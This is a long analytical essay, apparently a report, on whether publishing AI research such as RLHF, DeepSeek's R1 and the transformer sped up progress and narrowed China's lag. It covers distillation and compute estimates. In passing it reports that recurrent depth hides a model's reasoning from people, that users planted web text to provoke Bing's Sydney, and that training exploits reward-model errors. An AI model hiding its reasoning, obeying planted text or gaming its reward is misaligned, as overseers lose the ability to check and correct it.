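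People could also use R1 itself. They had downloaded its parameters 10.9 million times by September 2025, and its licence allowed them to train other models on its outputs. DeepSeek had done this with about 800,000 examples. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba scored 73% on the AIME after training on those examples, but only 47% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. So for a group with a small model, training on a strong reasoning model's outputs was more useful than following DeepSeek's reinforcement learning recipe.

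R1 wasn't the only source of the training method or of outputs to train on. Ten days before its release, another Berkeley group had published Sky-T1, which was trained on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ and advertised as a way to train a rival to o1-preview for $450. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5 and described a similar approach, which also worked without step checking or systematic search. The two companies had clearly made the same discovery independently. If DeepSeek had withheld its paper, other developers would still have had the central finding that week, though they wouldn't have had weights as good as R1's to download.

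R1 mostly had what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect, because it gave universities and smaller companies methods that the leaders already had. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its next reasoning model, o3, which scored 97% on the same AIME problems. Reasoning models have since gone far beyond school competitions, and one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

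OpenAI's later work offers a second test of secrecy. In September 2026 the press reported that its Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). A model with recurrent depth can run its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. That would make it harder for people to read the model's steps and see where they went wrong, a side benefit of chain of thought that Wei and colleagues had pointed out in 2022. The technique is also hard to keep secret. University researchers and their colleagues had published a language model with recurrent depth in February 2025, so once the press reported that OpenAI was using it, rivals had both evidence that the technique could work and a public paper to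 start from.

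## RLHF: safety research that helped make ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began largely as safety research. Its developers wanted AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognize but can't write down as a formula. RLHF also made language models much easier to use, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT with it. Critics therefore blame safety researchers for some of the acceleration those researchers feared. Paul Christiano and one of these critics tried to estimate that acceleration in weeks.

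### How the method works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used judgements from about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. OpenAI collected good answers, written by the contractors, to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning.
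2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fitted the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts. A reinforcement learning algorithm named PPO adjusted it so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. No person judged the answers at this stage.

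The reward model turns scores into predictions about people. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

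A reward model makes mistakes, and training against it tends to produce answers that exploit them. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model of step 1:

reward = r(answer) − β × ln(p_new / p_old).

Here p_old is the probability that the step 1 model gives the answer, p_new is the probability after further training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.3 points.

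Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop-days of compute, less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed, so any company that could afford to train a model like GPT-3 could also afford to fine-tune it this way.

### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues published the basic method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the same month as the transformer paper. They trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. After about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot could do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula.

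Christiano and colleagues listed ten earlier studies of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, the oldest from 2011, and described their own contribution as scaling the approach up to deep networks. But in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations.

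Applying RLHF to language took longer than Christiano had hoped. A prototype in mid-2017 used LSTM networks and didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated the posters, the figure was 43%. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their scores by about five points. OpenAI released the 64,832 comparisons it had collected, so rivals got data as well as a method.

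Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, spending more on alignment was at the time more cost-effective than training larger models. They presented this as good news for safety, but it was also business advice that competitors could read.

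OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. For the first step of training, its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

### The defence and the reply

Christiano defended the work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good. But the proposed remedies, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also require a model to learn from expensive human judgements, so researchers had to get the basic version working before they could test the remedies.

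On the costs, Christiano argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious faults. RLHF would matter more with time, but by then it would be ever more certain that somebody else would have developed it. Christiano's "wild" guess was that the work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. (The post also claims that holding RLHF back would have stored up a more abrupt change, which a later section takes up.)

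Conjecture replied the next month that few people were looking and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. Christiano remembers that most researchers considered the idea impractical, which supports Conjecture's reply.

Conjecture also argued that small early gains compound, illustrating this with a graph of two exponential curves, one slightly above the other, that drift further apart. The graph correctly shows a growing gap in capability, but readers could wrongly infer that the lead in time grows too. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 5%. The gap in capability then also doubles every year, but each milestone comes 26 days early, whether it is two years off or ten. The lead in time would grow only if the discovery also made progress itself faster.

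The other objection is that the excuse of a negligible speedup fails if everyone uses it. If a hundred safety researchers each bring dangerous AI forward by three days, together they may bring it forward by most of a year. The excuse that others would have done the work has a similar flaw. When two people would each have made a discovery without the other, neither makes a difference alone, but the discovery wouldn't exist if neither had done the work.

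That means a small individual effect can't justify a policy for the whole field, even if Christiano's estimate is right. Conjecture wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of safety, partly because money and prestige already encourage people to find reasons to advance them.

The benefits of the RLHF work, like its harms, depend on when someone else would have done it. A critic in the comments on Christiano's post remembered people saying that their RLHF work was valuable because it probably wouldn't happen without them. If someone else would have done it a year later, doing it early gave safety research an extra year but also accelerated AI by a year. Christiano named one argument for waiting, which is that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 and began working only with later models. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods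 to show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

### How $10 billion becomes one week or sixteen

The same critic credited ChatGPT with the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The critic thought most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable, arguing that people had been underestimating language models since GPT-3 and would have noticed sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. Christiano thought it would make more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

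The disagreement was partly a misunderstanding. The critic was counting all corporate spending on AI, and estimated it at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano was "probably happy to agree" that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5% to a total that large. Christiano guessed that such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

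The critic's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. A good part of the new money would go directly to building general AI rather than applications, so the critic guessed that a new dollar counted three to five times as much as the average dollar. The critic also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

So they agreed about the dollars and still differed several-fold about the time. A rough calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose that a year's progress is proportional to the year's investment, and that the $10 billion is spread over one year:

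| Assumption about the $10 billion | Progress comes forward by |
|---|---|
| It counts the same as other AI investment | 7 to 18 days |
| It counts three to five times as much | 3 to 13 weeks |
| It counts the same, but GPT-4 would have attracted it three and a half months later | 2 to 5 days |

In the last row, only the first three and a half months of spending, about $3 billion, is extra. Neither Christiano nor the critic calculated it this way. Christiano also considered diminishing returns, which would lower the figures, and the critic's higher estimate includes the effect of a worsened race.

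The total is also doubtful. Another commenter calculated that four large technology companies investing $50 billion each would each need about 55,000 people working on AI, and guessed that the major companies together spent about $50 billion. With the critic's $100 billion for start-ups, the total would be $150 billion, and $10 billion would be nearly 7% of that. The critic raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after UBS analysts reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

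Christiano had also complained that if ChatGPT deserved so much credit, then GPT-3, OpenAI's existence and Google's decisions must deserve comparable amounts, and the shares would total far more than 100%. He later qualified this in the critic's favour, because the squares of independent influences add up to the square of the total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent influences of $10 billion each.

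These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. The critic gave RLHF at least half the credit, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations.

### Was imitation nearly as good?

Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors compare the largest InstructGPT model with several alternatives, all built on the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3:

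| Alternative | Share preferring InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 as it was | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate the contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

(The carefully chosen prompt seems to do slightly better than imitation here, but the difference is within the margin of error, and the other comparisons in the paper put imitation ahead.)

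A preference of 73% is a clear advantage, though customers might well have paid for the less preferred model. The table also supports Christiano's point about cruder tricks. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the best one removed a large part of GPT-3's disadvantage. But training on the public task collections, which any rival could use, worked less well than training on OpenAI's imitation data. The collections were mostly tasks that a computer can mark, whereas 57% of what customers wanted was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

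Christiano relied on a different comparison, between two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. Head-to-head tests suggested a "real but modest" difference. But one commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT far better at conversation on the day it came out. Another suspected that RLHF did more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. Preventing bad answers may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product.

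This comparison isn't a clean test of imitation, because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, by training on model outputs that reviewers had rated highly. Some commenters counted this as a kind of reinforcement learning. The newer model may also have differed in other ways.

In May 2024, Patel asked John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, whether anyone could have made it with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said a single round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough. Several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs could have come "pretty close", he said, but that would have been "non-trivial". So there was a substitute for RLHF, but it also relied on people repeatedly correcting what the model wrote.

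The critic's best example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile and erratic replies. Citing a guess by Gwern, the critic argued that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF and that the resulting product wasn't viable. Others answered that Microsoft had done the training badly. Text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA were trained without RLHF, yet they did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Sydney also searched the web, so users could plant text online to provoke it. Sydney is weak evidence about imitation because it differed from other models in several ways and its training method is only a guess.

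For a mass-market chatbot, the critic's argument is stronger on balance. "Nearly as well" may be fair for the average answer, but a company offering a chatbot to everyone also has to worry about its worst answers.

### Who else had it?

The critic also disputed that RLHF was bound to happen, pointing out that by the time ChatGPT was released, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The critic said a year and a half had passed since GPT-3, but it was two and a half years, which makes the point stronger.

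But the critic overlooked DeepMind, which announced an assistant trained with RLHF, named Sparrow, in September 2022, after Anthropic had described one in April. Neither company discovered the method independently, though. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. Christiano also thought that Schulman, who turned to language models after GPT-3, would have done RLHF or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization.

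Work from outside this circle is better evidence. In a 2019 study cited by Stiennon and colleagues, Böhm and colleagues learned a reward function from ratings of 2,500 news summaries and trained a model against it. Other groups had used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. These projects were small and some came after the 2017 paper, so they don't prove that anyone would have built InstructGPT. But they make it unlikely that the method would have stayed unknown for many years once language models were worth selling.

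### The method and the launch

By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could all train an assistant with RLHF, but only OpenAI had put one on a free public website. ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than models that OpenAI had offered developers through its API for almost a year. One commenter rated it about level with text-davinci-003, which had come out days earlier and drawn far less attention. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to its conversational format, its easy access and the public's earlier ignorance of what language models could do.

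The launch therefore probably did much more to start the race than the papers did. If OpenAI had published nothing about RLHF after 2017, it could still have released ChatGPT on the same day, and Google would have had the same reason to hurry. Anthropic and DeepMind already employed people who knew the method. Secrecy would mainly have slowed companies that didn't, such as Meta, which used RLHF for the chat version of Llama 2 in July 2023.

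Withholding the InstructGPT paper alone might have delayed those companies by a month or two, since the summarization paper had already described the reward model, the penalty and the use of PPO. Withholding everything after 2017 might have delayed them by three to nine months. Both figures are guesses. The effect on the most advanced models would have been close to zero, because OpenAI had its own results whether or not it published them.

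### What has joined RLHF since

Developers have since found simpler ways to train on human preferences. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists three. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, drops the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the answer people preferred and lowers that of the one they rejected, both measured against the model's starting point. Identity Policy Optimization also learns directly from pairs of answers, but makes weaker assumptions about how preferences relate to scores. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization replaces the pairs with a label on each answer marking it as desirable or undesirable.

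In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model does much of the judging, using written principles. Christiano and colleagues had discussed a version of this at OpenAI. They thought a good enough model might predict people's judgements without new data. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) returns to examples of good answers, but uses them to learn a reward without explicit preferences.

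Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, supplements RLHF rather than replacing it. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 course, still teaches preference tuning as a step between instruction tuning and training on checkable tasks. In the lecture slides, Lambert says that reinforcement learning provides richer feedback on whole responses, but that supervised fine-tuning is a necessary foundation.

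This history only partly supports Christiano's claim about substitutes. Developers found many ways to use human judgements, so rivals didn't need OpenAI's exact method. But DPO starts from the same mathematical objective as RLHF and came six years after the 2017 paper, so it isn't evidence of what developers would have found without that work. Plain imitation, the substitute Christiano named, is now used mainly as the first step.

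## Whether open Western research narrowed China's gap

Chinese developers have built on all five publications, and their best models now trail the best American ones by roughly three to ten months, depending on the measure. Open publication is one possible reason the gap is so short. Others are distillation, open-weight models, researchers who change employers, and inventions made in China. Together, these factors have to offset a severe shortage of chips.

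### How far behind China is

Most measures compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are now Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

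The figure depends on which date counts as Kimi's release. Kimi was 52 days behind on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to it, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot released the model's parameters. The gap then grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index and lists its findings by date in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the group's method to cybersecurity alone. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

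| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, recent models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
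| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

China's gap on Epoch's index is longer than the open-weight gap partly because some earlier open-weight leaders were American. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, was only 71 days behind by Raschka's method when it came out in July 2024.

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a stronger reason to doubt the shorter figures. Developers can train on public test questions or similar text, sometimes without meaning to, and the scores then overstate what a model can do elsewhere. Release dates can also understate the leaders' lead because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Four to eight months is therefore a safer estimate of the gap than three.

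### What a company with a tenth of the compute can do

China's main handicap is compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

That last comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho on how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. Ho considers three ways:

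1. Invent better methods, and improve training data, faster than the leaders do.
2. Copy the leaders' methods.
3. Use the leaders' models, above all by training on their outputs.

A published method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If both adopt it and benefit equally, the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, plus a secret method that triples efficiency. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 30. If the follower copies the method, the lead shrinks to a factor of ten, because the leader still has more chips.

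Ho's main example of copying is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system. After DeepMind announced its results, outsiders knew the outline of the design, including that it used attention, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and published its paper on the same day as DeepMind. On the proteins that DeepMind had used to demonstrate AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Ho roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used half as much training compute. So knowing that such a system was possible, and the outline of its design, was enough for a team without DeepMind's resources to approach AlphaFold 2's accuracy but not match it.

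Ho's other example is DeepSeek's quick response to o1. Ho has also heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If so, ideas spread faster among rich companies in the San Francisco area than to China.

Ho doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage. A company that learned the leader's methods the moment a model came out would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them from having to find out what works. Economists find that companies benefit modestly from each other's research. According to one estimate Ho cites, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when others working on similar technology raise their research spending by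 10%. Better-resourced companies can also copy from those with fewer resources.

The argument about copying in both directions is weaker than it looks. Ho also observes that the most notable inventions, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute. If most of the valuable ideas start at those companies, publishing them gives more help to companies with less compute. In the example, copying the secret method cuts the leader's advantage from 30-fold to tenfold. If effective compute doubles every year, that brings the follower about 19 months closer. So copying could have narrowed China's gap a good deal even if, as Ho concludes, it can't close a tenfold gap.

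The measured gap is also shorter than a compute shortage alone would predict. Even if effective compute at the frontier grew tenfold every year, a company with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would be a year behind. Chinese developers are closer than that. Either the best of them have more compute than the comparison with MiniMax and Zhipu suggests, or they benefit from something besides equally good methods.

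Training became much more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index, while the first version of GPT-4 scored 126. This comparison doesn't show where the better methods came from.

### Papers, open models and people

The clearest evidence that published ideas helped Chinese developers is that the developers describe using them. DeepSeek tested DeepMind's rule for compute-optimal training before relying on it, and its reinforcement learning algorithm is a simplified version of PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. But every American company had access to the same ideas, so they better explain how Chinese companies could enter the field than why a few of them did so well.

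Open-weight models gave Chinese developers working designs as well as descriptions. DeepSeek's first large language model, from January 2024, largely followed the design of Meta's Llama models, as the company acknowledged in its paper. American open-weight models can't be an important reason for the short gap today, because Chinese companies now have the best open-weight models, and a developer at Moonshot would learn little from a weaker American one.

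Researchers also carry unpublished knowledge with them, but the evidence here suggests that it flows mostly towards the United States. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Ho, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Some knowledge may also have reached Chinese companies illegally. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). One indictment doesn't show how common such theft is, and nobody can count conversations between friends at different companies.

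### How much distillation explains

Ho thinks distillation is the most helpful of the three ways to keep up. A follower can buy answers from a model the leader has already paid to train, and train its own model on them. DeepSeek did this kind of training with R1's outputs and smaller Alibaba models. On one science test, the resulting models matched the scores of models that had needed several times as much pretraining compute, and on a mathematics test they matched models that had needed at least a hundred times as much. The saving is smaller across a broad range of abilities. Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute a company needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

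Training a model to imitate another doesn't take much text. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, assuming the 10 million exchanges that Anthropic alleges and about 10,000 tokens in each. But the student model has to be large enough. On the 2024 AIME, where R1 scored 80%, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 56% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. A lab trying to catch up probably also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, because imitation alone is unlikely to produce a model that reasons well in many settings.

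OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation early in 2026, and the White House did so in April. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu). They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

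The agencies also alleged that DeepSeek targeted the reasoning abilities of American models to train V3 and R1. The allegation is hard to reconcile with what DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees about R1.

Billions of tokens is enough to matter, because DeepSeek needed about that many to teach smaller models to reason, though it is very little compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. The agencies' figures can't establish how good the Chinese models would have been without those tokens.

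Reuters reported on the disagreement in November, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). An American official says in the report that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagree, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because American officials want support for restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their work.

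The documents show that distillation is widespread. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. They also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

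Given the timing, distillation looks more like one of several reasons China's gap narrowed than the main one. Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind on Epoch's index since 2023, but the distillation campaigns that the agencies describe go back only to about late 2024. Earlier, smaller efforts may also have helped. Just Security notes that Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Distillation may well have become the largest factor since then.

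Distillation doesn't depend on papers, so a company that publishes nothing but sells access to its best model can still help rivals, who can train their own models on its outputs. It can stop them only by catching them, which the White House adviser Michael Kratsios hopes will become easier, or by keeping its best models to itself.

### What Chinese researchers gave back

A shortage of chips gives a company good reason to look for savings, and Ho thinks it may also make researchers more willing to bet on risky ideas. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, published in May 2024, is a good example. When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For long texts, this takes a lot of memory. DeepSeek's models instead store one short vector for each token and compute the keys and values from it.

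The saving is easy to calculate for DeepSeek-V3, which runs 128 attention operations in each layer, with keys and values of 128 numbers each. Ordinary attention would store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's version stores 576, so the same memory can serve far more users or much longer texts.

DeepSeek also published group relative policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, which Western researchers widely adopted in 2025. Nobody outside the leading American companies knows how much those companies have used either method, because they no longer describe their training. But they could read DeepSeek's papers for free without disclosing their own methods to DeepSeek. Chinese openness also predates DeepSeek, since Baidu published a scaling study in 2017, before OpenAI published its own.

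Model outputs may also flow in both directions. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry said it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry had faced the same accusation for months, so its claim alone is weak evidence. But downloadable models would be easy to distill, and many of their licences permit it.

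Publication helped both sides in these exchanges, so an American company that wanted the whole field to stop publishing would have had to give up DeepSeek's papers too. But the exchanges don't make China an equal source of ideas. Both of DeepSeek's methods refine Western ones, and Ho sees no reason to expect companies with little compute to invent faster than the leaders, because experiments need compute and the leaders can pay more for talent.

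In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would therefore not cover DeepSeek's two methods, and covering them now would achieve nothing because foreign developers already have the papers.

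### If Western laboratories had closed earlier

If Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017, someone else would probably have found a similar design within six months to two years. Until then, Baidu and Alibaba would have lacked it, but so would OpenAI, which went on to push the frontier forward. Google's lead over everyone would have grown, at least in theory, but the gap between China and the United States might have changed little, because the American frontier would also have advanced more slowly.

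If Western labs had stopped publishing in 2020, after GPT-3, it would have made more difference to China. By then OpenAI had the transformer, its scaling laws and a working model. Chinese companies would have had to work out for themselves how to train compute-optimally and how to use RLHF on large language models, and they wouldn't have had Meta's Llama. A reasonable guess is that this would have put them another six to 18 months behind in 2022 and 2023. Adding up the delays estimated for single papers in the earlier sections would overstate the total, because a company can work on several problems at once.

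Most of that extra gap would probably have closed by now. Chinese companies could still have seen from ChatGPT what was possible, collected its answers and run their own experiments. Secrecy would also have required OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta and the universities all to withhold their findings. Any one of them could have ended it by publishing, and Meta had good reason to because it had no lead to protect.

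Keeping this research unpublished would also have slowed American companies, since they learned from each other's papers. People who care mainly about staying ahead of China would see that as a drawback, while people who fear the speed of AI progress might see it as the main benefit.

### Why the gap stayed short after the laboratories closed up

China did not fall steadily further behind after OpenAI and Google began to publish much less in 2023. If anything, it followed more slowly when the papers were open. For example, 27 months passed between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 and the release of GLM-130B, a well-documented Chinese counterpart from Tsinghua University and Zhipu. Withholding methods has not been enough to give American companies a lead of several years.

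The earlier papers may still have made a difference. Chinese developers could continue to build on everything Western researchers had published before 2023. They also spent far more on language models after ChatGPT, and had much better American models to learn from. Any of these factors could have shortened the gap while secrecy was lengthening it. Without the secrecy, the gap might now be two months, or there might be none.

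The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If the frontier advances twice as fast, a model that is still six months behind is twice as far behind in ability. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap with American AI may be widening.

Ho attributes the steady gap more simply to the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which hasn't changed much either. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who follows open-weight models closely, likewise says their long-term prospects depend more on economics than on ability. If they are right, the gap will depend more on chips and revenue than on what anyone publishes. American companies are building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies, cut off from the best chips, will struggle to match for at least the next two or three years. The leaders can also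 use that compute to run more copies of their best models on AI research, including unreleased models that nobody else can distil.

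## How the effect of one publication can be estimated

Every estimate of what a publication did rests on indirect evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened if, for example, the transformer paper had been withheld in 2017. Researchers can calculate how much compute the published method saves, measure how long rivals took to match it, look for people who found it independently, and ask experts what would have happened without the publication. They also have to convert savings in compute or money into months, which causes much of the disagreement.

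### How much compute a method saves

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate a method's compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
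4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step often requires a model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. They estimate that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20.

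For chain-of-thought prompting, Davidson and colleagues found a gain of more than 9 on many tests, though the model needs about ten times as much compute to answer each question. InstructGPT's gain was more than 3,900 at following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but it had no gain on many tests. The 3,900 is probably so high because a plain text predictor improves only slowly at following instructions as it grows, so matching InstructGPT through size alone would take an enormous amount of compute. It doesn't mean that RLHF made the model thousands of times better. The gain from a paper like this varies by task, so the figure that matters depends on what rivals wanted to build.

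The measure also leaves out most of what the scaling-laws paper offered. A forecast that a larger model will be better doesn't save compute, but it can determine whether anyone pays to train one.

### From 22,000-fold to 3,360-fold

The best-known estimate of overall progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 231 language models and fitted a version of DeepMind's scaling formula in which better methods stretch a model's parameters and training text a little further every year:

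L = A / (N e^(gt))^α + B / (D e^(ht))^β.

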